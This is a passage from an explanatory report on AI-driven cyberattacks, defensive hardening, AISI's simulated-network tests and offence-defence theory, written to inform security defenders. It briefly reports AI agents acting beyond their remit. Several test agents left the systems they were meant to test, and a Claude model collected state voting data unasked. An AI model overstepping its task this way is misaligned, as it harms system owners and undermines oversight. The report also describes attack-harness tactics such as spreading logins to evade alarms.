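Supporters of open models reply that security teams need these models too, and their best example is Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 in July. Vetted access now meets part of this need, since a team can arrange in advance for fewer refusals. It doesn't help if the provider or a government suspends the model during an emergency. Privacy is also a problem, because Anthropic normally keeps data from members of its vetted access programme, whereas Hugging Face avoided sharing data by running GLM-5.2 itself. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations store this data in cloud systems they control, but this is not yet generally available.

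The companies behind the open letter go further and argue that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei considers the opposite at least as likely. The Hugging Face case doesn't settle this, because it shows only that one capable company needed an open model. Attackers have used the same model. The case weakens the argument for a permanent ban, but the responders used GLM-5.2 to read logs, which didn't require the best hacking model. Developers could therefore wait some months before releasing the weights of each new model with much stronger hacking skills, while older open models remain available to defenders. Chinese developers would also have to agree to the delay, or criminals would download their models.

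## Defences that work whichever model the attacker uses

Some defences keep working even when strong models are widely available. A server that requires a physical security key is just as hard to log in to whether the attacker uses Claude, a downloaded copy of Kimi or no AI at all. Such defences don't need cooperation from AI developers, and they also work against agents that attack without being told to.

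Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) call such measures adaptation in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. Adaptation means reducing the harm from AI while taking as given which capabilities exist and who has them. Bernardi and colleagues expect society to need more of it as training gets cheaper. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3 had required.

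The essay *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* compares this with road safety. Road deaths began to fall around 1970, partly because of seat belts and speed limits, even though the number of vehicles kept growing.

### Avoid, defend, remedy

Bernardi and colleagues divide adaptation into three kinds of measure. Avoidance makes a harmful use of AI harder or less attractive, defence stops that use from succeeding, and remedy limits the damage if it succeeds. In their example, a criminal tries to get into an arms manufacturer's systems by using a model to write spear-phishing emails, which are deceptive messages tailored to their recipients.

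To avoid the attack, the company can make its employees' names and contact details harder to find, and the state can make punishment likely enough to deter the criminal. To defend against emails that arrive anyway, the company can train its staff and install software that flags suspicious messages. It can also limit access to the most sensitive files to a few people, who need a colleague's approval to open them. If the criminal still steals the files and sells them to a foreign government, false documents that the company planted among them can make the files less useful. For people who lose money to a scam, the remedy may be insurance or compensation.

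Agents weaken some of these measures more than others. An agent can keep searching for contact details that would take a person too long to find, and punishment deters only people who expect to be caught. Requiring a colleague's approval is still an obstacle, however well the model writes. Bernardi and colleagues offer the framework as a way to come up with measures and don't claim that these ones work, so the evidence for them has to come from elsewhere.

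### What each measure denies an agent

| Measure | What it denies an agent | Effect of faster attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Strong authentication, such as a passkey, which replaces the password with a key stored on the user's device | Entry with a guessed or stolen password | Keeps its value |
| Least privilege: each account gets only the access its job requires | A way from one account to everything else | Keeps its value |
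| Separated networks | A route from a breached machine to more important ones | Mostly keeps its value, though an agent finds gaps sooner |
| Secure defaults: products arrive with risky features switched off | Openings that the owner never knew about | Keep their value |
| Backups that attackers cannot alter | The chance to destroy the last copy | Keep their value |
| Short-lived credentials | Time to use a stolen key | Lose value unless the lifetime shrinks too |
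| Fast patching | A known flaw | Loses value unless patching speeds up too |

Patching becomes less effective as attackers get faster, because a company has to patch each flaw before they can exploit it. If attackers need ten days to turn a newly published flaw into a working attack and a company patches in seven, the company is never exposed. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the same company is exposed for six days, even though it patches as quickly as before.

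Companies also have more to patch. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the Linux kernel project fixed more than 1,000 flaws in a single month this autumn, although experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks. Attackers never use most flaws. According to Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities*, more than 40,000 flaws entered the public catalogue in 2025, while the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to use grew by about 400. A company can therefore gain a lot by patching that 1 per cent first. But the figure reflects what it cost to build an attack in 2025, and cheap agents may make many of the other flaws worth using.

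Paul Chichester of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects the way organisations arrange their systems to matter more because "we can't patch everything", according to Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To "Get Ahead"*. For example, an old hospital scanner that nobody can update is much safer on a network that the internet and the office computers cannot reach.

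Short-lived credentials also limit an attack only if they expire before the attacker has finished using them. A key that expires after a day is useless to someone who buys it a week later, but exploit_agent built and ran its whole attack in under six hours. If the key lasts 15 minutes, the agent has to keep stealing new ones, and each theft is another chance for somebody to notice. Short lifetimes help less if the agent controls a machine that receives fresh keys automatically.

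The other measures don't depend on the defender being faster, but they have gaps too. Malware that captures a logged-in session gets round a passkey, just as it got round the passwords on stolen Claude accounts. Backups can undo the kind of destruction JADEPUFFER caused if the company has practised restoring them, but they can't stop a thief who threatens to publish stolen data.

### How well hardened networks hold up

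The NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, but found that none of the weaknesses involved were new and that good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Similarly, in the Hermes case, sound settings kept an agent out of software with known flaws. But the NCSC can only describe attacks that somebody noticed, so it may have missed attackers who quietly used new flaws.

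Tests on simulated networks are less encouraging. In April, however, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the intelligence agency responsible for Australia's cyber security, took some reassurance from AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview. The model often got stuck where the network was divided, particularly between office computers and industrial equipment, and needed further guidance from a person.

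By December, stronger models had beaten a harder test, AISI's Zero Energy network. AISI designed it with the NCSC to follow many good security practices, and planted no flaw for models to find. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke through in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168, more than three times the estimated $50 for a break-in by the Cairn attacker but still trivial for a criminal with a valuable target.

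The network had no security team, and a setup error gave the models more internal access than AISI had intended. The NCSC warns against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. The precautions did stop GPT-5.6 Sol, a strong model from July, every time. But the NCSC expects open-weight models to roughly match the Astra models during 2027. Hardening will then have to slow an agent long enough for somebody to stop it. That is still realistic, because the NCSC finds today's attack harnesses noisy and easy to detect, though it warns that future ones may be stealthier.

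### Why controls should fail separately

A company's controls, like a model's refusals and classifiers, work best together if they fail on different attacks. Suppose a company protects its customer records with a login check, a separated network and an alarm, and each fails in 10 per cent of attacks. If the failures are unrelated, all three fail in 0.1 per cent of attacks (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

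Suppose that one administrator's password can switch off all three controls, and that attackers obtain it in 5 per cent of attacks. All three would then fail together about 50 times as often. Testing them one by one would not reveal this, because each may still fail 10 per cent of the time overall.

| Attacks in which a shared weakness defeats all three | Each control fails | All three fail |
|---|---|---|
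| None | 10% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 10% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 10% | 5% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |

Adding a fourth control would barely help if the same password could switch off all four. Agents make this problem worse because they can try every account and setting until they find the shared weakness. At Hugging Face, a single stolen credential gave access to several server clusters.

A company's own agent can also be a shared weakness. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe a purchasing agent with broad access to a company's finances, email and contracts. An attacker who compromises one minor tool the agent uses gains all this access, and can change contracts and approve payments without triggering an alert. The permission check and the alert fail together because both rely on the agent's identity.

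Companies that use the same supplier can also share a weakness. According to the advisory firm Sibenco, the break-ins during Anthropic's tests, a similar incident at Meta and one at OpenAI all arose in test environments run by the same outside firm, Irregular.

A company can make its controls more independent by giving its backups a separate administrator login, storing logs where an intruder on the main network can't change them, and having staff approve large payments on a different device. Buying three security products helps much less if staff manage them all from one account.

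### Testing with the organisation's own agents

Even a well-configured network becomes less secure over time. Somebody opens a connection for a contractor and forgets to close it, or an update resets a safe setting. If such openings appear at random times and every test finds them, each one stays open for an average of six months with yearly testing, or three and a half days with weekly testing.

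Agents could make weekly or even daily security tests affordable. A company has an agent try to break into a defined set of the company's systems. A person checks that each weakness is real, staff fix it, and the agent tries again to confirm that the fix works. The NCSC points out that the harnesses criminals now use were originally designed for this kind of testing.

There is good evidence that agents can find the weaknesses. Mozilla's 271 repairs in one version of Firefox came from such a search, and the Australian Signals Directorate notes that Mythos found familiar kinds of flaw there, but many more of them and much faster. On AISI's Zero Energy network, the Astra models found ways in that the designers had not planted. But neither result comes from comparing companies that test continuously with companies that don't. It is reasonable to expect continuous testing to reduce break-ins,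 since attackers are running much the same search, but nobody has yet measured the effect.

The NCSC's concerns about testing include leaks of information, access to live systems, how long a provider keeps the data, and whether the test is legal, Digital Watch reports. An agent may also leave the systems it was meant to test, as several did in July. The NCSC recommends starting with whatever is visible from the internet and having both AI and people verify the results. Under Australian guidance from July, a person should approve any irreversible action by an agent that works on defence, Sibenco writes.

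Attackers have an easier time because they don't care if they crash the system. NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* quotes the security researcher Halvar Flake: "All offensive problems are technical problems, and all defensive problems are political problems." A defender who wants to shut down a server has to persuade the people who depend on it.

This matters even more for agents that respond to attacks. The British government wants "red" agents to look for weaknesses and "blue" agents to contain break-ins as they happen, Futurescot reports. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, is developing the project at national level, according to CPO Magazine. However, David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, has warned that autonomous defence is not yet mature enough to rely on. A blue agent that wrongly isolates a hospital's records system could do as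 much harm as an intruder, and an attacker might deliberately provoke it into doing so. For now, agents are better suited to finding weaknesses than to deciding which systems to switch off.

### What governments advise

In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) and the Australian Institute of Company Directors published advice for company boards that lists measures in order of urgency.

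| Stage | What boards should see to |
|---|---|
| Immediate | Shut off unnecessary access to systems; find and fix software flaws |
| Short term | Replace old systems, strengthen logins, cut unnecessary privileges, prepare for incidents |
| Medium term | Use AI for defence, under human supervision |
| Longer term | Design new systems to be secure from the start |

The advice also includes questions for directors to ask managers, such as whether the company could still respond if attacks took hours instead of days. This question is useful because a company can test the answer in an exercise. The stages have no dates, though, and an organisation with a lot of old equipment may need years to finish the "short-term" work.

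Placing AI third is sensible for most organisations, since a company that can't fix the flaws it already knows about gains little from finding more. Australia's Department of Home Affairs went further and told government agencies that they did not need the most advanced models to stay protected, according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. The Zero Energy result makes that claim harder to accept, at least for agencies that foreign spies want to break into.

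The NCSC's latest advice, from 1 December, is stricter about speed. According to KBY Technologies, the NCSC asks organisations to take whatever they can off the internet and patch the rest within hours. It also considers any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date.

The NCSC issued interim advice on 20 August for organisations that run their own agents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* describes it in detail. Organisations should first decide how much autonomy an agent needs, then run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that blocks network connections unless somebody has allowed them. Each agent should have its own identity and credentials that expire as soon as is practical. A separate program can add the credentials to the agent's requests,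 so the agent never sees them and can't leak them.

The NCSC also wants a named person or group to be responsible for each agent, and suggests running experiments in office hours until the controls are shown to work. That limit would have hampered Hugging Face's attackers, who did most of their work over a weekend. Staff should be able to stop an agent at once, which may mean cutting both its network access and its connection to the model. The same principles protect a company from outside attackers, and they limit what an attacker gains by hijacking the agent.

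### Who pays for those who cannot protect themselves

Advice to boards does little for a clinic or a village water supplier with no security staff. Some of the harm from a break-in at such organisations also falls on patients, customers and other companies that the attackers reach through them. They therefore tend to spend less on security than its value to everyone would justify. NCSC's *Cyber chief* blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed and calls for urgent investment, but someone still has to decide who should pay for it.

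Software makers are in the best position to pay for secure defaults. If a software maker spends $1 million to make safe login the default for 100,000 small customers, it spends $10 per customer and protects even those who never read any advice. It will probably pass the cost on in its prices, but that is still far cheaper than every customer hiring an expert.

Defaults in new products don't protect old equipment already in use. The case for public money is strongest where replacing such equipment protects people who have no say in the decision, such as a hospital's patients. Bernardi and colleagues want governments, philanthropists and companies all to contribute. AI companies have offered subsidised access to their models, but that doesn't pay for new equipment such as a hospital scanner.

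Bernardi and colleagues also suggest compensation schemes, which spread the cost after an attack. Compensation could make organisations less careful, so a scheme might pay in full only if the victim had taken basic precautions. But money paid afterwards would not keep patients alive during a power cut. For critical services, they also recommend spare capacity and practice, such as backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting the electricity grid.

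### Identifying agents and their operators

A website usually can't tell who is behind an agent that visits it. The NCSC encourages organisations to make their agents easier to trace by running them from internet addresses that others can look up and adding identifying details to the messages they send. Bernardi and colleagues mention a similar idea, in which companies that offer agents would give each one an identifier and log its activity.

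Labels that identify who runs an agent would be most useful in accidents. Hugging Face waited a week to learn whose agents had attacked it, and a clear label could have led to a phone call on the first day. But the label might have been lost, because the agents worked partly through an outside server whose address would have pointed to someone else.

Criminals would not comply with a rule to label their agents, because labels would help websites block the agents and help police find the criminals. They control the harness, so they can leave the label out or copy one from an honest company. A website could guard against copied labels by requiring each agent to sign its requests with a secret key that only its operator holds, but attackers also steal keys.

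Labels could still help if enough honest operators used them. Suppose 1,000 agents visit a website and criminals run 10 of them. If no agent has a label, criminals run 1 per cent of the unlabelled agents. That share rises to about 9 per cent if 90 per cent of the honest agents have labels, and to about half if 99 per cent do. The website could then watch the unlabelled agents much more closely, or refuse to let them do anything sensitive.

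A criminal's agent can avoid this by posing as a person with an ordinary browser. To catch it, the website would have to make people prove they are human, which takes up honest visitors' time and may reveal who they are. Websites could reasonably ask for such proof before a bank transfer, but not before letting somebody read a page.

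## Whether better AI favours attackers or defenders

Defenders can make break-ins harder, but they may not be able to respond as quickly as better AI makes break-ins easier. The offence-defence balance is how hard it is to attack successfully compared with how hard it is to prevent attacks. Experts disagree about whether AI will shift it towards attackers or defenders.

People disagree partly because they use "offence-defence balance" to mean different things, including spending, damage and difficulty, as *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out. If AI made break-ins cheaper while better backups made each one less harmful, someone measuring spending and someone measuring damage would report opposite trends. The paper also argues that it is more useful to look for ways to help defenders than to ask which side is ahead. That may be right for someone funding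 research, but a developer deciding how long to hold back a model needs to know whether defenders will be better off when the delay ends.

### How more effort can help attackers first and defenders later

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. Earlier writers had often treated the balance as a fixed ratio, such as three dollars of attack to overcome each dollar of defence. Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that the ratio can change with the amount spent. For example, an invader can go round a wall that covers half a country's border, so a complete wall is much more than twice as useful.

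They apply this idea to zero-days, which are flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender doesn't. Suppose a program has N flaws, and the attacker puts in enough effort to find A of them and the defender enough to find D. If the two sides search independently, and neither A nor D is larger than N, the attacker can expect this many zero-days:

A × (N − D) / N

When attackers and defenders each search only a little for flaws, they mostly find different ones, so more searching by both gives the attacker more zero-days. Once both search a lot, the defender finds nearly every flaw and leaves the attacker few to use. Better search tools have the same effect as extra effort by both sides, so they should help attackers at first and defenders later, other things being equal.

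As a simplified example, suppose a program has 100 flaws and each side independently finds any given flaw with probability p. On average, the attacker finds 100p flaws and the defender misses a share 1 − p of those, which leaves the attacker with 100p(1 − p) zero-days.

| Chance of finding each flaw (p) | Flaws the attacker finds | Usable if the defender patches every flaw it finds | Usable if the defender patches half of them |
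|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 9 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 9 | 49.5 |

If the defender patches everything it finds, the attacker does best when p is 0.5, and any further improvement in the tools helps the defender. If the defender patches only half, the attacker has about 50 usable flaws at p = 0.9 and gains from every improvement. The defender must patch more than half of what it finds before better tools can help it. By May 2026, maintainers had patched 14 per cent of the serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. At that rate, the attacker in the example would have about 79 usable flaws at p = 0.9.

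One side may also have better tools. Suppose there are 100 flaws, and the defender patches every one it finds. If the defender has a 0.9 chance of finding each flaw and the attacker has a 0.5 chance, the attacker is left with 5 zero-days. If the chances are reversed, the attacker has 45. Developers who give defenders early access during the adaptation buffer are trying to create the first situation.

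### What the example leaves out

The example gives the expected number of flaws, but an attacker may need only one. Even at p = 0.99, when the attacker can expect about one zero-day, the chance of having at least one is 63 per cent. The falling numbers in the table are therefore less reassuring for a company whose survival depends on a single program.

The example also assumes that the two sides search independently. If both use the same model, they will probably find many of the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe show that this helps the defender. In the extreme case, both find the same 90 flaws, and a defender who patches them all leaves the attacker none to exploit. Human searchers seem to find far fewer of the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite an argument by the security researcher Eric Rescorla that attackers are unlikely to have found the flaws that defenders fix, which would make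 defenders' searches nearly useless.

Programmers keep adding new flaws, too. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defenders would win decisively only if their tools found a large majority of the flaws faster than new ones appeared. The example also leaves out the time users take to install a patch, attackers who use a stolen password instead of a flaw, and defences such as alarms and separated networks that might still stop an intruder after a break-in.

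Some conflicts never turn in the defender's favour. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of a warship under missile attack. Each interceptor has some chance of missing, and the ship can't launch enough of them to cover the whole sky, so when both sides fire more, more missiles hit the ship. Defenders need to cover every point of attack. The makers of a single well-funded program might manage that, but it is hard to imagine anyone doing it for all the old equipment connected to the internet.

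### What AISI's test networks measure

AISI has tested how far models can get through simulated company networks without help. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first to complete The Last Ones, a small and weakly defended network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The model averaged 22 steps, and the next best model averaged 16. Claude Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, a network that includes industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary computer systems.

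*Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview beat both networks. AISI then needed a harder test and spent five months building Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps. The Astra models beat it the first time AISI tested them. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected Zero Energy "to hold for a lot longer" (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

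| Network | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

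In Zero Energy, the models started with a connection to the network but no login, and had to take control of the Windows computers in the research division. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released about two and a half months earlier. The fastest run cost about $50, the same as the estimate for a break-in in the Cairn campaign, though the Zero Energy target was much better protected.

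The conditions favoured the models. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), AISI stresses that it had disabled the safeguards, so an ordinary customer could not expect the same results. The network had automatic protection on its computers but no active defenders. The setup error that gave the models extra access was a misconfigured router, which let them pass as machines already inside the network. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) adds that one of Windows' built-in protections was off and that the software lacked patches from September onwards.

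Other conditions may have made the task harder than a real attack. No person guided the models, and AISI thinks a better harness or a bigger budget could improve their results. The network also had none of the forgotten machines and careless users that real intruders rely on. These differences make it hard to tell how a typical company would compare with Zero Energy, but a company with no staff watching its network has little reason to think it is safer.

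Real products seem to be harder. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that evaluates models' hacking skills, reports tests on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39 per cent of the hard challenges, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category, Elite. Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, so the grades are only a rough guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model.

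Models have improved faster than AISI expected. It measures how long human experts take to do the hacking tasks that models can complete reliably. In November 2025 it estimated that this time was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The revised rate means almost sixfold growth in a year, rather than almost threefold. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better still. Developers can't easily avoid this growth, because AISI thinks hacking skill increasingly comes from general progress in programming and autonomy, as The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports.

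These tests are strong evidence that attackers' tools are improving, but they can't show whether attackers are gaining on defenders, because a simulated network stays the same while the models get better. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, AISI increases the attacker's effort and keeps the defender's fixed. A fairer test would give a defending team the same model and time to prepare.

### Black October

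In October 2026, so many security problems came to light that people in the industry began calling the month "Black October". The most serious was PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, the programming language used by an estimated 70 per cent of websites. The flaws were about ten years old, and an attacker could use them to take over the computer running an unpatched site.

*The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that several groups used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find the flaws. They planned to release a patch before describing the problem, but word got out more than six hours early. Dan Lorenc, who released fixed software ahead of schedule, said his team had learned the previous Friday that something was coming in PHP and had found the same flaw independently that night.

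That supports the idea that searchers with similar tools find the same flaws. But an attacker who heard the same hint might have found them just as quickly, so finding the same flaws helps defenders only if they can patch first. On 21 October, the US cybersecurity agency CISA had seen no attacks using the flaws. By 26 October it had listed them as under attack and given federal agencies three days to fix their systems, Lake reports.

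Most of the other events had little in common with this one. Several details below come from *Octobre noir* (2026) by Le Fil IA, a French news service whose AI-written articles no person reads before publication, so those details need confirmation. SentinelOne's *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly in Cybersecurity* (2026) also mentions that Chinese-linked hackers used agents to attack a cloud supply chain, which appears to be the ARTEX case.

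| Event | AI's part in it | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| PHP2Shell | Researchers used AI to find the flaws | Attackers were using them by 26 October |
| A flaw in GitLab, a platform for software developers, present since 2014 | Not established | GitLab issued a patch |
| Attack on more than 2,250 organisations that use Microsoft 365 | Hackers used ARTEX, an open harness for security testing | Privileged access in some cases within three hours |
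| Weak keys at eMudhra, an Indian company that certifies websites | A researcher says Claude broke them in one request | eMudhra is leaving the business |
| Tampering with updates for the backup program AOMEI Backupper | Not established | Users received malicious software between April and July |
| A Claude model collected voting data from a Georgia state website unasked | The model acted without instructions | It read public vote totals, not voters' records |

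One of eMudhra's keys was reportedly the number 4. A person could have broken it with a calculator, so the case is better evidence of eMudhra's weak security than of Claude's ability. The tampering at AOMEI had ended months before October. The Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* (2026) argues more generally that a newly reported flaw is not an attack, and that a rise in reported flaws need not mean an equal rise in successful break-ins.

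Nobody seriously disputes that AI sped up the search for flaws, but people disagree about what the month's events meant. Mowshowitz quotes a former OpenAI researcher, Joshua Achiam, who compared the month to the start of March 2020, just before the pandemic lockdowns. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) write in *AISN #84* that AI played a significant role in many of the incidents and that the incidents added to fears of a "hackpocalypse". Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The cyberpocalypse is here — sort of* that the disaster AI companies had predicted was real but looked different from what people had imagined.

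Lambert (2026) is calmer in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*. He expects the number of reported flaws to keep rising for a long time and then level off, and thinks the strain on security teams "seems like the system working". That reasonably describes PHP2Shell, because friendly researchers found the flaws first. But security teams would also be exhausted if the system were failing, so the strain alone doesn't support either view.

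### How little skill an attacker needs

*Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* (Geller, 2026) describes a study by the security company CrowdStrike of four groups of hackers that used agents in the same month. Two groups had sophisticated harnesses, but the two with simple ones still broke into "numerous organizations". CrowdStrike concludes that the main limit on the size of such a campaign is how much the attacker can spend on tokens, and that engineering skill matters less. It expects low-skilled hackers to become much more dangerous within 12 months.

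If CrowdStrike is right, every cut in the price of a capable model allows more attacks. At the median costs in Zero Energy, $10,000 would have bought about 23 break-ins with GPT-6 Astra and about 60 with its successor. There are also many more unskilled attackers than skilled ones, so helping them could do more harm than making experts slightly better.

Four groups are too few to support a general rule, though, and CrowdStrike, which sells protection against such attacks, chose them from the attackers it had noticed. The novice who breached 14 companies with Claude and Codex fits its account, but nobody found evidence that he earned anything from the data. Attackers may now need little skill to break in but still need skill to turn stolen data into money.

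### Why attackers might stay ahead

Junfeng Yang, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Lake that AI is making old flaws easier to find and exploit, while defence has not sped up. People still have to test and install each patch, a delay attackers don't face.

The average level of security also matters less to attackers than the weakest targets do. The Cairn campaign cost roughly $4 an attempt. At that rate, if only one company in 100 neglected security, a break-in would cost about $400, which is still cheap if a victim's data is worth thousands. Almost every company would have to improve its security before this kind of crime stopped being profitable.

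The theory that defenders gain in the end assumes that they invest. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that many companies may not, and that an attacker who invests will gain against a defender who doesn't. A small clinic that doesn't invest in better tools stays at the same point on Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve while the attacker improves.

This is a persuasive account of what organisations with old equipment or little money face over the next few years. The case for a permanent advantage depends on patching remaining slow, but phones and web browsers already install most updates automatically. Yang himself thinks the imbalance could be temporary, because an AI running alongside a website might one day apply urgent patches without interrupting it.

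### Why defenders might overtake them

A program has a limited number of flaws, and its makers can search for them before they release it. They have the source code, which attackers often lack, and one patch can protect millions of users. Once the makers patch a flaw, attackers have to find another, and each is harder to find than the last. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox, which is consistent with the start of such a process.

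Defenders can also slow an attack down. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) notes that they can require a person's approval for risky actions, limit how fast data leaves the network, or lock an account after several failed logins.

Better models may eventually make less difference, because if an older model already finds practically every flaw in a program, a newer one can add little. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* warns that a head start would then give little advantage, so the outcome would depend on whether the capability itself favours attack or defence. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model suggests that it favours defence for flaws in well-maintained software.

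This argument is weakest at the step from finding flaws to fixing them on every machine. PHP's maintainers had a patch ready, but attackers still found sites to attack within days. Like the head start from early access, the argument therefore works best for software that one company runs or updates itself, and worst for old equipment.

### AI as a normal technology

Some people doubt that AI will change the balance as quickly as either of these arguments implies. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They distinguish between improving AI methods, turning them into useful products, and getting people to adopt those products. Each step takes time. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years, until their owners redesigned whole buildings around it.

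They also doubt that test results predict practical effects. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 per cent on the American bar exam, but that was little evidence of whether it could do a lawyer's job. A tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's own checks but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. By the same reasoning, a model's perfect score in attacking a small simulated network with no defenders could exaggerate the threat it would pose to a bank.

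They think governments should make society more resilient and avoid drastic restrictions, which would do more harm than good if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology. Many of the measures that protect companies from agents, such as strong logins and tested backups, provide this kind of resilience. The best evidence for this position is probably the NCSC's finding that good practice would have stopped nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it had seen.

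But the reasons they give for slow adoption apply mostly to defenders. Hospitals adopt new tools slowly because mistakes can be serious and regulators are strict. Criminals have no regulator, and a failed attempt may cost them $4. In *AI Hacking Incidents*, the share of reported AI attacks in which AI did some of the work itself rose from zero in 2024 to 45 per cent in 2026, which looks much faster than adoption over 40 years. If attackers adopt AI quickly while hospitals and water companies take decades, AI can be a normal technology for most of the economy and still favour attackers for a long time. However, criminals depend on some slow-moving parts of the economy, such as banks and buyers of stolen data, which may limit the damage from easier break-ins.

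### How each side responds to the other

Attackers and defenders both keep adapting, so an advantage measured one month may be gone the next. When maintainers publish a patch, attackers can study it to learn what the flaw was. Maintainers therefore keep the flaw secret until the patch is ready, but the more people they warn in advance, the more likely it is to leak, as happened with PHP. Leaks are more dangerous when a model can find the flaw from a hint.

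Attackers also adapt to alarms. Today's attacking agents are often fast and noisy. If companies learn to catch them, the remaining attackers will be those whose agents work quietly. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* notes that many human intruders already go slowly to avoid setting off an alarm. But a slow agent breaks into fewer companies a week and gives defenders more time to patch.

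Attackers can also spread their activity across many targets. Le Fil IA reports that the ARTEX attack made about 2,900 login attempts a minute. Divided evenly among 2,250 organisations, that is little more than one a minute at each, which might not trigger an account lock or an alarm. A company such as Microsoft, which sees all its customers' logins, could recognise the pattern much more easily. If it succeeded, attackers would shift towards organisations that run their own systems.

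Small changes in an attacker's speed can have large effects on how often attacks succeed. Suppose an intruder must get past five layers of defence and has a 20 per cent chance of passing each one before somebody notices. One attack in 3,125 succeeds. If a faster agent raises the chance at each layer to 40 per cent, about one in 98 succeeds, and the defender needs nine layers to restore the original odds. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* finds the same pattern in a more detailed model. Defenders can compensate for lost speed by adding layers in proportion, but if they don't, the number of attacks needed for a breach falls exponentially. The calculation assumes that the layers fail independently, which few companies can be sure of.

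The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that developing AI to protect systems may also speed up attacks, and treats how to steer the balance between attack and defence as an open question. Both sides can use a tool that finds flaws, but a criminal has little use for one that tests and installs patches. Funding patching tools is therefore safer, even if finding new flaws attracts more attention.

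### What would tell the positions apart

The main positions predict much the same events up to now, but different ones later. One would expect more reported flaws, more attacks and tired security teams both at the start of a lasting attacker advantage and in the first half of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve.

| What to measure | If attackers stay ahead | If defenders overtake them | If AI is a normal technology |
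|---|---|---|---|
| Serious flaws that the newest model finds in each release of a well-tested program | Stay high | Rise, then fall | Change gradually |
| Share of known flaws that users have patched | Stays low | Climbs well above half | Climbs slowly |
| Cost of a break-in at a typical company | Keeps falling | Falls, then rises | Falls much less than in tests |
| Victims' total losses | Grow as models improve | Grow, then shrink | Grow far more slowly than test scores |

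The number of flaws in each release is the easiest of these measures to collect. If Mozilla searched every new version of Firefox with the strongest model available and kept finding fewer serious flaws, that would be good evidence that defenders can reach the point where better AI favours them, for at least one program. It would be weak evidence about other software makers, because few have Mozilla's staff or can update their users' copies automatically.

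Losses matter most to the public but are the hardest to measure, since many victims never report an attack. Insurers, who hold some of the best records, could compare claims from customers who patch within days with those from customers who take months. If both groups' losses rose together as models improved, fast patching would be becoming less effective. If only the slow group's losses rose, the main problem would be getting defences installed. The comparison would be especially useful in 2027, when the NCSC expects open-weight models to roughly match the ones that beat Zero Energy.
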